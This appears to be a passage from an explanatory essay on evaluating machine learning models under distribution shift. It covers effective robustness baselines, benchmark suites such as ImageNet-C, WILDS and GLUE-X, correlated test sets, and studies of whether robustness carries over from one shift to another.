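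A higher ID score can even go with a lower shifted score. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same tissue images. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, but the trade-off became obvious when they used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. They also found some degree of inverse correlation on four of five other datasets.

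This can happen when a feature helps on the ID data but misleads on the shifted data. For example, counting shared words helps an entailment classifier on MNLI, but the more it relies on this shortcut, the worse it does on HANS. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear case that adding such a feature can lower the ID error while raising the shifted error. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the correlation.

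There is less evidence of inverse relations for language. Teney and colleagues ran no language-inference experiments, but they cite another group's results on three entailment benchmarks, where methods with higher ID scores had lower shifted scores. The same group found a positive relation for question answering, where the shifts were milder.

Inverse relations may be more common than published comparisons suggest, because researchers usually keep the version of a model with the best ID score. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Yang and colleagues may have missed the pattern in GLUE-X too, because they tested only the version of each model that scored best on GLUE's validation data. An earlier version might have scored lower on GLUE and higher on the shifted sets.

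The strength of the relation also depends on the test set in more recent work on medical images. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) compared 44 chest X-ray models on data from outside their training source. The correlation between rescaled ID and shifted scores was between 0.79 and 0.83 on three datasets, but only 0.45 on a fourth. That fourth dataset tests only for pneumonia, while the ID score covers 14 labels. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, so a model some distance from the fitted line is not necessarily unusually robust.

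### Models with different training data

If two models have different training data, no single test set is in-distribution for both, and which one looks more robust can depend on the test set chosen.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, demonstrated this with image classifiers trained on either ImageNet or YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared to have higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an ID test set that does not match its training data, so the baseline predicts a low shifted score for it. An ordinary shifted score then looks like unusual robustness.

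The problem affects a well-known claim about CLIP, a type of model that learns from images paired with captions. CLIP models lose much less accuracy than earlier classifiers on many shifted versions of ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes their high effective robustness to the training data. Training on a random subset of the same data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, so on this account effective robustness depends on the data's source rather than its size. Shi and colleagues argue that much of the apparent gain comes from using ImageNet as the ID test set for models that never trained on it.

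They propose using one ID test set for each source of training data. With two sources, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the distance above or below it. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on each source separately and on mixtures of the two.

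For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero when the baseline used two ID test sets instead of one. The new baseline also predicted shifted scores much better. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, it explained 98% of the variation, up from 22%. The models' shifted scores stayed the same, so this result doesn't show that CLIP does any worse on unusual images.

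The same issue arises in question answering. Awadalla and colleagues found that models answering without any training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in the prompt, lay well above the trend for fully trained models. Part of this advantage may come from not specialising in one dataset, since effective robustness fell when they trained GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024. But SQuAD is not in-distribution for a model that has never trained on it, so the model's SQuAD score may understate its ability and make the baseline too low. The best prompted model had higher effective robustness than the best fully trained one because it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD, while their scores on the other datasets were similar.

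Shi and colleagues did not test their method on language, and it would be hard to apply to most current language models. It requires knowing each model's training sources, which developers often keep private, and having a separate ID test set for each source. It also assumes that the training sources resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted data. A model pretrained on much of the web may already have seen text like the shifted test set, or even the test set itself. The shifted score can still be measured for such a model, since it needs no ID score, but it is uncertain whether the data is shifted for that model.

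## The argument that many different shifts encourage general robustness

Shifted scores, drops and effective robustness all describe how a model did on particular test sets, but in use the model will also encounter shifts that nobody tested. Supporters of broad suites argue that testing on many different shifts helps with this problem, because a model is unlikely to do well on all of them without general robustness, meaning that it tends to maintain its performance under many kinds of shift, including untested ones.

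### The case for breadth

An early, explicit version of the argument comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by altering ImageNet's photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The alterations, which they call corruptions, fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They write that better results on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous".

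A classifier's score on each corruption is the sum of its errors over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. This division puts corruptions of different difficulty on a similar scale. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%.

Dan Hendrycks explains in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), that he and Dietterich used many corruptions to make the benchmark "harder to game" and to screen out weaker methods. They also fixed the list in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to change the criteria later or to report only the corruptions on which their method does best.

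Other researchers have given similar reasons for breadth. *WILDS* combines ten datasets, ranging from tumour images to computer code, to cover "a broad range of real-world distribution shifts". It cites GLUE and SuperGLUE as examples of how a shared benchmark can focus researchers' attention. For language, Yang and colleagues complain that earlier tests of robustness covered only one or a few tasks and so missed many of the models' limitations. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) call for benchmarks with "new, unusual, and extreme distribution shifts", including some that are hard for people, to find where a system breaks.

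*Unsolved Problems* also claims that a system becomes more robust the more experience it has of unusual situations. That is a claim about training. A test leaves the model as it was, so a suite can encourage robustness only through what developers do to improve their scores. The argument for broad testing therefore seems to need three premises:

1. A developer can meet a single shift with a special-purpose fix, which does little for other shifts.
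2. When a suite contains many unlike shifts, a separate fix for each one costs more than a general improvement.
3. What works on many tested shifts tends to work on untested ones.

People draw two conclusions from this argument. The first is that developers who compete on a broad suite have more reason to look for general improvements than developers who compete on a single test set. This rests mainly on premises 1 and 2, although the search is only worthwhile if general improvements exist. The second is that a high score on a broad suite is a reason to expect good performance on shifts outside it. This depends on premise 3 and on how the model got its score.

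A suite can give developers a good incentive to improve general robustness and still be weak evidence that they have done so. If developers spend a year raising their scores on a public suite, some of that work will probably help on other shifts and some will not, and the score does not show how much will.

### Special-purpose fixes and their cost

Premise 1 is easy to accept. A spelling corrector applied to a sentiment classifier's input would fix most of the typing errors in a test set, but it would not help a classifier trained on film reviews to classify reviews of phones. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training an image classifier on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle other types.

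Training a network on one kind of noise may not make it robust to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried stability training, which teaches a network to give similar answers for an image with and without added noise, using uniform noise at several strengths. Every version had a higher mCE than the ordinary ResNet-50, and the training did not help even with the kinds of noise in ImageNet-C. They concluded that testing such methods requires a diverse test set.

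They also give a good example in support of premise 2. When they ran a noise-removal filter on every image before classification, the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. The filter seems to have removed fine detail from images that had no noise, which cancelled any gain on the noisy ones. A benchmark containing only noise could have made the filter look like an improvement. Hendrycks wanted a broad benchmark to screen out methods like this.

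But the filter did harm because it changed every image. A fix that acts only when needed can do little or no harm, as when a spelling corrector leaves the correct words in a clean test set alone. A developer could go further by training a specialist classifier for each source in a suite and adding a program that recognises the source and picks the specialist. Researchers have tried something like this for images, with a mixture of experts for corruptions known in advance. Such a system could do very well on every part of a suite and still give no benefit on a source it did not recognise.

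A single network can also learn several fixes at once. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on images altered with a mixture of impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and motion blur. The error on test images with impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise. In another experiment, adding many alterations unlike the test corruption hurt much less than adding a few similar ones helped. Premise 2 therefore looks doubtful for developers who know the test corruptions and can train on them. Fifteen fixes may take little more work than one, because the developer only has to run fifteen short programs over the training images.

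Natural shifts take more work to fit because they require labelled text from each source, but for GLUE-X most of that text is already public. A developer could add Amazon reviews, SNLI and SICK to the training data. This could also happen by accident with the two paraphrase tasks. Yang and colleagues use QQP as a shifted test set for MRPC, and MRPC as one for QQP, so a single model trained jointly on all the GLUE tasks would have learned from both. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training on each task's own data and allowing no data from the test sources, labelled or unlabelled.

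### Training data that resembles the test

Defenders of broad suites can reply that training on the test alterations should be forbidden. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that networks should not be trained on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly if they have done so. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise.

Mintun and colleagues show that a developer can obey this rule and still fit the benchmark. They trained classifiers on images with random alterations other than motion blur, then tested them on images with motion blur. Classifiers trained with geometric alterations, such as shifting the image sideways, did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better than it. The geometric training overlaid shifted copies of an image, and the result looks like blur.

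To see how general this was, they trained a classifier with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple alterations. For each combination, they used a neural network's internal features to measure the distance between a test corruption and the most similar altered image that the training could produce. The rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6 on 12 of the 15 corruption types, so classifiers usually did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training.

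If similarity to the benchmark explains a method's success, the method should do worse on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new types of corruption and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, setting severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing the training methods' results, so they did not choose corruptions to defeat those methods. The figures below are average error rates in per cent, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

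| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
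| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method made more errors on the new corruptions, by between 0.7 and 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, was level with AugMix on ImageNet-C. AugMix blends several differently altered copies of an image, and it kept about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth and fell from fifth place among the seven methods to last. (The gains in the last three rows are less exact, because those models had different training settings.)

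Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on altered training images for their robustness. Between ImageNet-C and the new corruptions, these models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent direction, so the new corruptions were not simply harder. For these models, the ImageNet-C result was a fairly good guide to performance on the new corruptions. This suggests that a score on a suite is better evidence about unseen shifts when the training method relies little on the kind of shift in the suite.

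The results also give some support to the argument for breadth. All seven methods beat ordinary training on the new corruptions, and the ones with more varied alterations tended to keep more of their gains. Mintun and colleagues conclude that robustness to unknown corruptions is achievable. However, almost all of the apparent progress from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian came from two of the ten new corruptions. When Mintun and colleagues left those two out of the average, the methods had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, respectively, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

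### Who chose the shifts

Even if no developer tried to fit a suite, a high score would support a conclusion about other shifts only if the tested shifts were reasonably representative. Similarly, a poll of 15 people is weak evidence about a town if seven of them come from the same two families.

ImageNet-C is open to this objection. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no occlusions (objects partly hidden from view), translations or rotations. Noise and blur make up nearly half of its 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often they occur in the real world, but the mCE gives each type the same weight however common it is. Their companion benchmark does include translation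 and rotation, and measures how often a classifier changes its answer as an image gradually changes.

*WILDS* comes closer to real use because it was developed with experts in each application, but its datasets are not a random sample. Each had to show a large drop in performance, and *WILDS* left out shifts that caused no appreciable drop. Each also had to include data that gave researchers a realistic chance of solving the problem, such as training examples from several hospitals. *WILDS* therefore does not represent developers whose models will face a mild shift or who lack such training data. BOSS favors difficult datasets, which has a similar effect.

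Drawing a random sample of shifts is probably impossible, because nobody has a list of all the shifts that a language model will encounter, and two reasonable people could divide the same changes into different types. For example, a move from film reviews to product reviews could count as one shift or as a separate shift for each type of product. An average over "all shifts" therefore has no definite value until someone decides how to count them.

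This is a much bigger problem for the conclusion about evidence than for the one about incentives. If the aim is to stop developers from relying on narrow fixes, the shifts have to be varied, but they need not occur in realistic proportions. A rare and extreme shift can be useful because a narrow fix fails on it. Treating the score as a forecast depends much more on premise 3, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found no method that consistently improved robustness on the shifts they tried.

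### Held-out shifts and renewed suites

If developers can fit their models to a public suite, researchers can test the finished models on something else. Mintun and colleagues compare the alterations used in training to training examples, and the corruptions in the benchmark to test examples. On this view, ImageNet-C is a dataset of only 15 examples. Researchers with a dataset that small would normally use one part to adjust their methods and keep another for the final test.

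Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated some of this by supplying four extra corruptions for tuning a method, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. Mintun and colleagues object that these are too similar to the 15 in the test. Tuning a method on speckle noise also prepares it for Gaussian noise, so a good result on Gaussian noise is weak evidence about unfamiliar corruptions. Likewise, if a developer tunes a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews, tweets would be a better final test than Yelp reviews, which are a new dataset but hardly a new kind of shift.

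Held-out shifts also stop being held out once enough people have used them. The ten new corruptions were a good check in 2021 because the training methods predated them, but developers today can look them up before designing a method. Someone therefore has to keep making new shifts, as *Unsolved Problems* recommends, or keep some private.

If the test sets change every year, however, a higher score may reflect easier shifts rather than better models, and researchers lose some of the protection against changing standards that Hendrycks wanted from a fixed list. One solution is to use a fixed public suite to guide development and compare methods, then test the finished model once on new, dissimilar shifts to see how far its gains extend. With this arrangement, the public score matters mainly as an incentive, and most of the evidence about unseen shifts comes from the new tests.

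### Why variety matters more than number

A suite can contain many test sets without much variety. To see the effect of this, suppose that a model's result on test set j, after allowing for its ID score, is

resultⱼ = g + eⱼ,

where g is the model's general robustness and eⱼ is an effect specific to that shift. For example, a model might do unusually well on Yelp because its pretraining included a lot of restaurant reviews. Averaging over many test sets should reveal g, because the shift-specific effects partly cancel out.

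How much they cancel depends on how similar the shifts are. Let each effect have variance σ². If the effects are independent, the average of k of them has variance σ²/k. If every pair has correlation r instead, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. That is the variance one would get from

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent effects, so n can be called the effective number of shifts. With 13 test sets and r = 0.5, it is 13/7, or about 1.9.

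The correlations in the table are invented for illustration, and real test sets would not all be equally correlated.

| Test sets (k) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 13 | 13 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At r = 0.5, therefore, however many test sets are added, together they count as no more than two independent ones. Two test sets with a correlation of 0.1 give a higher n than any number with a correlation of 0.8.

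The four sentiment test sets that Yang and colleagues use in GLUE-X (IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart) show how this can happen. All four consist of online reviews by customers or viewers, and IMDb, like the training data, is about films. Something that helps a model on one, such as familiarity with how people complain online, will probably help on the others. If r were 0.8, the four would count as about 1.2 shifts, and adding a fifth review site would hardly change that. Together they contain about 4.85 million reviews, which makes each score more precise but does not reduce the effects that the four sources share.

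GLUE-X limits one effect of this similarity by averaging within each task first, so the four review sets together make up one eighth of the final score. If Yang and colleagues had averaged all 16 pairings of task and test set directly, reviews would have made up a quarter. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns that physical AI benchmarks that repeatedly measure the same capability can give it too much weight in an average.

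Measurements on other suites also suggest that the number of parts is a poor guide to variety. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) proposes a measure called effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent ways a benchmark separates models. It equals 1 if every part ranks the models the same way. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, have an effective dimensionality of only 1.7, and two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96. A function-calling test with 20 categories has an effective dimensionality of 1.5. *BenchScope* is not about distribution shift, but *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar result for a set of 54 benchmarks, mostly for AI agents. Its selection procedure found only 12 in which every pair had a correlation below 0.7.

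Effective dimensionality is related to the formula above but gives larger values. For k equally variable scores with the same correlation r between every pair, it equals k / (1 + (k − 1)r²), which is 3.25 for 13 scores at r = 0.5. Sha and Zhao treat it as an upper bound. It also depends on which models are compared. For example, the leaderboard's scores for mathematics and multi-step reasoning correlate at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188.

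These figures also describe raw scores, whereas r in the formula describes only the shift-specific effects. Raw scores can be correlated simply because some models are better at everything. Even after accounting for ID scores, a correlation between two shifted test sets may come from general robustness, which the suite is supposed to detect, or from something the two test sets happen to share. Results on Yelp and Amazon cannot separate these explanations because the two have so much in common. General robustness would be a much more plausible explanation if the models that did unexpectedly well on Yelp also did so on the grammar items from school exams.

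## Whether robustness to one shift carries over to another

Researchers can measure whether models that do unexpectedly well on one shift also do so on a different kind of shift. This partially tests the argument for broad suites, which depends on robustness extending to untested shifts. If robustness rarely extends from one known shift to another, there is little reason to expect it to extend to unknown ones. Most of the studies use images. Their answers to whether robustness carries over range from "usually" to "no clear trend", and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compare.

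### Artistic renderings and French shops

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues collected natural shifts that change different properties of an image. The 30,000 artistic renderings in ImageNet-R, such as paintings, toys and embroideries, mainly change an object's texture. In StreetView StoreFronts, a classifier predicts the type of business from a photograph of a shop. The 200,000 training photographs were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera, and each shifted test set changes only one factor, either the year, the camera or the country.

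The table gives error rates in per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for four versions trained on altered images.

| Training | ImageNet photographs (ID) | Artistic renderings | North American shops (ID) | French shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style Transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
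| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

Style Transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment cut the error on renderings by 5 to 6 points and changed the ID error by a point at most. None of them reduced the error on French shops by much. All five classifiers had error rates 28.6 to 29.5 points higher on French shops than on ID images, so the small differences in the last column mostly follow the differences in ID error. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops have different architecture and designs, and altering the texture of training images may not prepare a classifier for those differences.

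On the shop photographs, they tested only training on altered images, because they could keep each version of the photographs for just 30 days. Larger models or more pretraining might have helped in France. The changes of camera and year don't help answer the question, because they raised the ordinary classifier's error by less than 1.5 points, which left almost nothing to improve.

Gains carried over better between shifts that resemble each other. Every method that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. On a fourth dataset, which shows clothes at unfamiliar sizes, angles and zoom levels, no method raised the score on shifted data much more than the score on ID data. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, for example, raised both scores by 3.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that robustness is more complicated than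 the single number researchers often use to measure it.

### One kind of shift in several datasets

The shifts in that study come from different datasets, so it is hard to tell whether a method failed because of the kind of shift or because of something else about the data. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tried to separate the two. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, and made the shifts themselves by choosing which images to train on. If the task is to name an object's shape, for example, they can vary its colour in three ways:

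- **Spurious correlation:** in training, most squares are red and most hearts are blue, but in testing, colour says nothing about shape.
- **Low-data drift:** red objects are rare in training and as common as any others in testing.
- **Unseen data shift:** there are no red objects in training.

The test images contain every combination of shape and colour equally often, so if a method's results on one dataset differ between shifts, the reason cannot be that one test set is harder.

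No method was always best. Under spurious correlations, CycleGAN did best on average. It learns to change one attribute of an image, such as colour, so it can create combinations of attributes missing from the training data. Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet did best. It was also among the best under unseen data shift, but only because it did well on the four datasets of simple objects. On tumour images from a new hospital, the best methods were altering the training images and DANN, which trains a network to ignore where an image came from. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, changing the network's architecture worked best.

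Whether altering an attribute of the training images helps depends on whether that attribute matters for the task. Wiles and colleagues found that randomly changing colours was essential on two of the datasets of simple objects but harmful on the tumour images, presumably because colour is useful for recognising tumours. Swapping the label and the attribute can also change the result. When they asked for an object's colour and withheld some shapes from training, every method generalised perfectly, but this was not so when they asked for shape and withheld some colours.

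These results are consistent with some gains carrying over. Pretraining gave a strong boost on many combinations of dataset and shift, and a method can help almost everywhere while rarely coming first. Wiles and colleagues also plot improvements over an ordinary ResNet without removing the part due to better in-distribution performance.

It is also unclear how *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* chose which version of each model to test. The published paper says it mostly used validation data with the same distribution as the test data, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have, but the 2021 preprint says most of the experiments used validation data from the training distribution.

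### Predicting one shifted score from others

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, did account for the ID score. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 versions of nine types of network pretrained on ImageNet and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and shifted datasets. They looked for measurements that could predict a network's error on the shifted data.

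For each pair, they calculated each network's distance from a fitted line, much as for effective robustness. They then correlated these distances with another measurement, such as the networks' error on ID images with artificial corruptions. The final figure is an average over all pairs, with each of ten tasks weighted equally.

Error on artificially corrupted images added almost nothing to in-distribution (ID) error as a predictor of error on natural shifts. Its average rank correlation with error on natural shifts was 0.44, only slightly below the 0.49 for ID error, but it fell to 0.01 after adjusting for ID error. Networks that did well on corrupted images tended to do well on natural shifts because they were better at the task in general.

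Error on other natural shifts was a much better predictor of the shifted error, the best that Wenzel and colleagues tried, and it still added information after the adjustment. One task, for example, uses photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For a network trained on photographs, they could use its average score on paintings and cartoons to predict how well it would recognise sketches.

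This is some of the best evidence that robustness can carry over, but cartoons and sketches have a lot in common, and a network that recognises objects by their outlines will probably do well on both. The evidence is weaker for shifts from different tasks. Robustness to shifted versions of ImageNet added little to ordinary ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of robustness on the tasks used for fine-tuning. On some pairs of datasets, many networks had nearly the same ID score but very different shifted scores. If some networks were robust in general, the same ones should have had the best shifted scores on each of these pairs, but the order seemed largely random.

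Some types of network may still have a small general advantage. The ResNet-50 and a transformer called ViT-B both had an average ID error of 12.4%, but on the shifted datasets the ResNet's error averaged 40.6% and the ViT's 38.4%. The ViT had more pretraining data, so its architecture may not be the reason. Wenzel and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so some of the differences between individual networks are due to chance, which would weaken the correlations.

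Artificial blur closely resembles natural blur but has little in common with the change from photographs to cartoons, which may explain why the result for corruptions seems to contradict the one for blurry photographs in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The two studies also measured different things. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that the same methods reduced both kinds of error, while Wenzel and colleagues looked for an association beyond the one expected from ID error.

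For language, the study of question answering by Awadalla and colleagues also accounts for the ID score. They found that updating only a small part of a model made it neither more nor less robust than updating all of it. Among models trained on only a few examples, those that learned to write out the answer in response to a prompt were more robust than those with a new output layer for marking the answer in the passage.

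The study's main comparisons use the average score over all 15 shifted datasets, so they show less about carry-over than 15 datasets could. If a training method raised the score on Reddit posts and lowered it by as much on medical articles, the method would appear to have no effect. The average can therefore follow the ID score closely even if scores on the individual datasets don't move together.

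### Evidence that gains are consistent

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached the most optimistic conclusion, in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They used the same three kinds of shift as Wiles and colleagues and added combinations, such as a training set in which colour predicts shape and some background colours are missing. They evaluated 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models across 168 pairs of training and test data, with 33 pairs from each of five datasets with labelled attributes and one from each of three real-world datasets.

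In experiments on image models, methods that improved results under one shift tended to do so under the others, even if they were designed for only one. Simple alterations of the training images worked best overall. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, although adding another shift to a spurious correlation made almost no difference.

The evidence for consistency is a comparison of raw accuracy with that of an ordinary ResNet18. Part of the gain may reflect general improvement at the task, because the image alterations also raised accuracy when the training data had no shift. The training sets were small, and one had 65 images of simple objects, with a test set of 1,280. With so few training examples, extra variety is likely to help whatever the shift.

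The averages also hide differences between datasets. The table shows mean accuracy for ResNet18 and three groups of methods. "Controlled" covers the five datasets in which Jeon and colleagues created the shifts, and "real-world" covers wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour images.

| Method | Controlled, no pretraining | Real-world, no pretraining | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, pretrained |
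|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.43 | 53.91 | 81.53 | 61.64 |
| Altered training images (4 methods) | 69.84 | 51.22 | 83.71 | 68.29 |
| Removing spurious correlations (3 methods) | 64.74 | 47.87 | 77.84 | 61.52 |
| Generalising from one source (4 methods) | 63.22 | 53.40 | 80.68 | 67.77 |

Without pretraining, all three groups beat ResNet18 on the controlled datasets but did worse than it on the real-world ones. Altering the training images raised scores by 7.4 points on the controlled datasets and lowered them by 2.7 on the real-world ones. With pretraining, it raised scores on both. Jeon and colleagues describe the controlled and real-world results as agreeing, which fits the pretrained networks much better than the others.

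Calculated from their table, the correlation between controlled and real-world accuracy across the 20 methods and architectures with both scores is about 0.28 without pretraining and 0.49 with it. Neither is high enough to justify choosing a method for the real-world data by its controlled results.

General-purpose models not trained on these datasets, including GPT-4o, show an even larger difference. They averaged 82.31 on the controlled datasets, about as well as the pretrained networks, but only 32.18 on the real-world ones. The real-world tasks are specialised, so the low score may reflect missing knowledge more than a lack of robustness.

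### Evidence of no stable pattern

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in language models. It cites two earlier language studies that used several shifted test sets. Gupta and colleagues (2024) examined which test sets are still difficult for fine-tuned models. Sun and colleagues (2023) came closer to this question by ranking several models on each test set and correlating the rankings. However, they did not account for in-distribution scores or for the size and quality of the models, so strong models may simply have ranked high on every test set.

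Boglioni and colleagues deal with this by following one model at a time through its training. They fine-tuned OPT models, from 2022, and OLMo2 models, from 2024, on either MNLI or SNLI. The models came in seven sizes altogether, from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model on the other dataset and on six more. Four of the six appear in the suites above: RTE and WNLI from GLUE, and HANS and ANLI, whose creators designed them to make models fail. SciTail has pairs based on science exam questions. PAWS has pairs that use nearly the same words in a different order and may or may not mean the same thing.

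They removed all examples labelled "neutral", so the model only had to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, and guessing would get about half right.

#### Removing the ID score

Two shifted scores will usually rise together during training because the model is getting better at the task. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains once the ID score has been accounted for. Boglioni and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

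1. Save the model at several points during training, called checkpoints, and measure its ID score and all its shifted scores at each one.
2. For each shifted test set d, fit a curve f that predicts the shifted score from the ID score.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint t. The remainder, or residual, is eₜ = shiftedₜ − f(IDₜ).
4. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the residuals for two test sets, ρ = corr(e¹, e²).

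The residual resembles effective robustness, but its baseline comes from other checkpoints of the same model and not from other models.

An invented example with four checkpoints and two shifted test sets, A and B, shows how much this can change the result. The fitted lines are f(ID) = ID − 5 for A and f(ID) = 0.5 · ID + 25 for B.

| Checkpoint | ID score | Score on A | Predicted A | Residual A | Score on B | Predicted B | Residual B |
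|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 54 | 55 | −1 |
| 2 | 70 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 3 | 80 | 73 | 75 | −2 | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| 4 | 90 | 87 | 85 | +2 | 67 | 70 | −3 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.81, while the residuals (actual minus predicted scores) have a correlation of −0.67. Both scores rise during training, but when the model does better than expected on A, it tends to do worse than expected on B. The checkpoint that most exceeds its predicted score on A would therefore probably not exceed its predicted score on B.

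Wenzel and colleagues removed the influence of in-distribution (ID) error from only one of the two measurements they correlated. This can make a real association look weaker, but it cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.01 for artificial corruptions, because removing the influence of ID error from both measurements would hardly have raised it.

#### Results for OPT and OLMo2

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations. The same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Larger models did not show stronger correlations, and neither training set produced clearly stronger correlations than the other. Fitting straight lines gave much the same results as fitting the flexible curves used in the main analysis.

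The table shows how much a single model's accuracy can vary from one shift to another. Its scores are averages over three training runs on SNLI, using the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score from each run.

| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | WNLI | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
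| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 64.6 |

OPT 30B, the largest OPT model in the study, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. A researcher who had tested it on only one of the two would have concluded either that it copes well with new data (from MNLI) or that it had learned nothing that transfers (from PAWS). OLMo2 32B, also trained on SNLI, scored 69.6% on PAWS, so a model can do better than guessing on PAWS after that training.

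Whether OLMo2 32B is more robust than OPT 30B depends on the dataset. The two models score similarly on SNLI, MNLI and RTE, but OLMo2 32B is about 20 points ahead on PAWS and WNLI and 16 points behind on SciTail.

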